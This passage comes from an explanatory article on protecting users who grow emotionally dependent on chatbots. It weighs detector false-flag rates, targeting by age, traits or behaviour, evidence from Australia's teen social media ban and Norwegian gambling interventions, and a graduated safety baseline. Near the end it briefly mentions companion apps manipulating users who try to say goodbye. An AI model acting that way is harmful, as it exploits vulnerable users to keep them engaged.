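To help those few people, a company has to find them without wrongly flagging too many others. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical detector that identifies 90% of affected users and correctly clears 99% of the others.

| Per million users | If 0.15% are affected | If 5% are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Affected users | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,350 | 45,000 |
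| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | 9,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 83% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns and raises almost the same number of false flags, but the 5% column has many more real cases. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. The rate on a companion app might be closer to 5%, though nobody knows the true figure. The detector's flags could therefore be reasonably reliable on Replika and mostly wrong on ChatGPT.

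Whether 12% is good enough depends on how the company responds to a flag. There are about seven false flags for every correct one, so acting on them is worthwhile only if the average benefit to a dependent user is more than seven times the average harm to someone flagged by mistake. A message suggesting that the user talk to a friend could easily meet that condition, because most people would ignore it and carry on. A call to a relative almost certainly wouldn't, because for every dependent user correctly flagged, about seven families would hear worrying news about someone who was fine, and seven people would learn that a company had told a relative about their private conversations.

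When 83% of flags are correct, stronger measures are easier to justify. But a ban can hurt even people who were flagged correctly. Many Replika users were distressed when the company removed a feature they relied on, and suddenly cutting off a dependent person could cause similar distress.

Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue, based on their work on companion chats, that more intrusive measures should require stronger evidence and that automated detection alone should never justify a high-stakes measure. They believe a false alarm can damage a relationship that the user finds supportive.

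False alarms also build up over time. If the detector ran every week and its mistakes fell on people at random, about 41% of unaffected users would receive at least one false flag in a year. A company could reduce this by acting only when a second, equally accurate check also flagged the user. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, about 92% of the remaining flags would be right even if only 0.15% of users were affected, but the company would miss another 135 real cases. In practice, the mistakes would overlap. For example, both checks could wrongly flag a novelist drafting a lonely widow's diary, and would probably do so again the following week.

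### Age, traits or behaviour

A company can choose which users to protect by the group they belong to, by a trait such as loneliness or a diagnosis, or by how they behave with the chatbot, but each method has problems.

| | Age group | Loneliness or diagnosis | Behaviour in conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company needs | A birth date, identity document or face scan | Sensitive facts about health or relationships | Private conversations, followed over time |
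| Risk of stigma | Low for teenagers, higher for older adults | High | Depends on whether the company keeps the label |
| Easy way to evade it | Use an adult's account | Lie or skip the question | Avoid certain phrases, or change apps |
| Who it misses | Dependent adults | Dependent people without the trait | People who never write about their need |

Targeted protections are easiest to defend when they are based on age, even though there is little evidence that teenagers become dependent more easily than adults. Xu and colleagues generally oppose sorting people into groups but make an exception for minors. They worry that thousands of pleasant, ordinary conversations could teach a child what to expect from a relationship before the child can question those expectations. A company could not rely on a warning sign to decide when to step in, because no single conversation would contain one.

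The same argument doesn't apply to every group someone might call vulnerable. Xu and colleagues describe a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If older, ill and isolated people each have separate rules, a company has to decide which to apply. If it always chooses the strictest, the user with the most problems gets the most restricted chatbot, which may be the opposite of what would help.

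Targeting protections by loneliness or diagnosis seems the worst option. These traits predict dependence weakly, and asking about them gives people a reason to lie. Someone who learns that admitting to depression makes ChatGPT more restrictive probably won't admit it again, and might hide it even in a crisis. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (2026) describes a related "protection paradox" in research that uses AI to study people's online lives, in which efforts to identify and protect vulnerable people extend the surveillance and labelling that put them at risk.

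Letting people choose their own protection avoids most of these problems. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) proposes a kind of advance directive, in which users decide beforehand how a chatbot should respond if they start to struggle. Piet could ask ChatGPT to suggest ringing his sister whenever he writes after midnight. Nobody would need to diagnose him, and he would be less likely to resent advice he had written himself. But he would have to recognise the problem first, and he could cancel the instruction at the moment he most needed it.

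Behaviour is a better guide to who needs protection than traits because it is closer to the dependence itself. Suh and colleagues suggest watching for a drift towards emotional use instead of screening people when they sign up. Nguyen and colleagues would look for recurring combinations of behaviours, such as deferring to a chatbot's judgement while becoming distressed by it, because each behaviour alone may be harmless.

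Targeting protections at dependent users requires software to read everyone's intimate conversations. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could keep the results as permanent profiles or use them to increase engagement. A list of users who can't bear to be without a chatbot would be valuable to anyone selling subscriptions. Nguyen and colleagues also ask who gets to decide how much comfort from an AI is too much, especially for people with few other places to find it.

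Xu and colleagues propose limiting the intrusion by having a chatbot respond to situations instead of classifying people. It would infer only what it needs for its reply, let users dispute its judgement, prefer reversible measures, and let each assessment expire. This would work well for a sudden crisis, but it is harder to apply to dependence, which they say is visible only across many conversations. To notice that Piet has turned to ChatGPT before every difficult call since April, a system must keep some record of his earlier conversations. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that current systems can't reliably do what they propose.

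Regulators could target the product rather than the user. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of the roles that AI companions play, recommends stricter requirements for riskier roles such as romantic partner, including independent audits and easy account deletion. This approach requires no information about any user. It would suit an app that sells virtual girlfriends but is harder to apply to ChatGPT, which can go from proofreader to confidant within a single conversation.

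### Evidence from social media and gambling

None of these approaches has good outcome data for chatbots, but governments and companies have tried similar ones elsewhere. In December 2025, Australia banned under-16s from having accounts on major social media platforms. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that the country's internet regulator found more than eight in ten Australian teenagers still using social media three months later. Most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before, and their parents knew less about what their children were doing. The regulator blamed ineffective age checks.

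The ban did have some effect. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that account ownership fell from 52% to 42%, with significant drops for YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. Three months is also very early to judge such a law.

Many children got around Australia's under-16 social media ban without having to trick a face scan. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a commercial poll in which only 31% of children had ever been through one. Close to half of those, or roughly 15% of all the children, said they had passed as over 16. Moon's *Australia's social media ban may not be that effective, study finds* (2026) reports on another study, which attributed the ban's weakness to platforms letting users declare their own age. Stricter checks would probably catch more children, but they would also require more adults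 to hand over a face scan or identity document.

A child who gets past an age check, such as a 14-year-old who passes as 18 on a companion app, may be worse off than before, because the platform now treats them as an adult. This is a good reason to make the adult version reasonably safe too, regardless of how easily adults become dependent.

Australia's social media ban could lead children to turn to chatbots instead. The regulator found no statistically significant change in their chatbot use, according to *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026). But most children were still using social media as much as before, so few needed a substitute.

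Gambling offers better evidence for targeting. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* reports a randomized trial by Jonsson and co-authors among the top 0.5% of customers, by annual spending, at Norway's state-owned gambling company, Norsk Tipping. The researchers formed 1,003 sets of three similar gamblers. In each set, one received a phone call about their gambling, one a letter, and one nothing.

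The trial measured theoretical loss, the amount a person would expect to lose given their bets and the odds. Over the following year, it fell by 30% among those assigned a call, 13% among those assigned a letter and 7% among the rest, according to *Reaching Out to Big Losers*. So the call seems to account for about 23 percentage points of the reduction and the letter for only about 6. Calling everyone may have a smaller effect, because the published yearly curves cover only the 596 sets in which the study went to plan, and people who answer such a call may be readier to change.

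This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to help heavy users without restricting them. It also suggests that a human voice can help much more than a written message, which is about all that chatbot companies offer now. However, Norsk Tipping could find its biggest spenders by sorting its accounts by spending. A chatbot company can sort its users by hours, but the list would mix dependent people with programmers and novelists who use the chatbot for work.

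Norway also tried a universal measure in 2006, when it banned gambling machines from accepting banknotes. *Gambling consumption and harm* reports that young people then gambled less often, whether they had been light, moderate or frequent gamblers. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and the review describes the evidence on such measures as sparse. Still, supporters of universal design hope for this pattern, in which a small inconvenience for everyone reduces use even among the heaviest users. Stopping companion apps from manipulating users who try to say goodbye would be a comparable change.

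Norsk Tipping now combines the two approaches. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* reports that its customers can lose at most 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month, or 2,000 if they are aged 18 to 20. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* describes a survey of 2,352 customers, in which four-fifths liked the overall limit and very few gambled elsewhere after reaching theirs. It also cites a review by Delfabbro and King, who thought mandatory limits might be the only effective kind but warned that high-risk gamblers could move to less regulated companies. Switching would be much easier for chatbot users, who can open a rival app in a minute.

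A single limit also suits some people badly. *One size does not fit all* argues that a universal loss limit can be too loose for poorer gamblers and too strict for richer ones. Similarly, a two-hour chatbot limit would interrupt Nora during a long translation but might never affect Piet.

### A baseline for everyone, with graduated steps

The most promising option is to give every user a safer product and add further protections only for those who show signs of trouble. The baseline could include honest answers about being an AI, no pressure to stay after a user says goodbye, and warning before a major change to the chatbot's personality. These measures have little downside for most users, and a company can provide them without knowing who is vulnerable.

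Further steps would depend on how strong the signs were and how long they had lasted. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if a user keeps asking a chatbot to settle emotional questions, it could first ask what the user thinks. If someone starts to treat it as their only source of support, it could encourage them to consider other sources. If a companion's behaviour repeatedly upsets someone, it could explain that its memory or personality might change. None of these steps prevents a person from continuing to chat, so a false alarm does little harm. Anything stronger, such as contacting a relative, would need better evidence and a human decision.

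*SLIP & ETHICS* (2026) describes an early version of this idea for an AI journaling service. The system moves from observing to warning to escalating, an approach borrowed from stepped care, in which patients start with the lightest treatment likely to work. In a stress test, it missed all eight cases of worryingly elevated, high-energy states. With a more capable model, it detected up to six of them and raised no false alarms in ten cases of healthy absorption. The test was very small and didn't measure dependence, but it shows that stepped protections only help if the system detects when they are needed.

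Supporters of privacy can object that this option targets help at a few users but requires software to read everyone's conversations. Companies already scan conversations for suicide risk, but tracking someone's attachment over months is more intrusive. They could make it less so by analysing conversations on the user's own device, deleting old assessments and barring marketing teams from seeing any assessments. Users should also be able to refuse the tracking and still get the baseline protections. Some dependent people would refuse and miss the targeted help, but this seems acceptable because it lets everyone else confide in a chatbot without being watched.

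A graduated system also lets companies do very little. They could show a few simple prompts, set the threshold for stronger measures so high that hardly anyone reaches it, and call the result proportionate. Their revenue depends partly on the users the system is meant to help. Shi and colleagues propose separating emotional support from engagement targets and requiring independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with less human contact. Audits would be more useful if they also covered how many users reached each step and how those users were doing some months later.

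The hardest objection to answer is that gentle steps may not work on people who are already dependent. Piet already knows everything a reminder would tell him. The Norwegian trial suggests that a phone call from a person might do more. Chatbot companies would need to pay for these calls and offer them only to users who agreed in advance, since an unexpected call about their private conversations would be alarming. But nobody has tested whether a call that persuades people to gamble less would also help someone who needs a chatbot for comfort.
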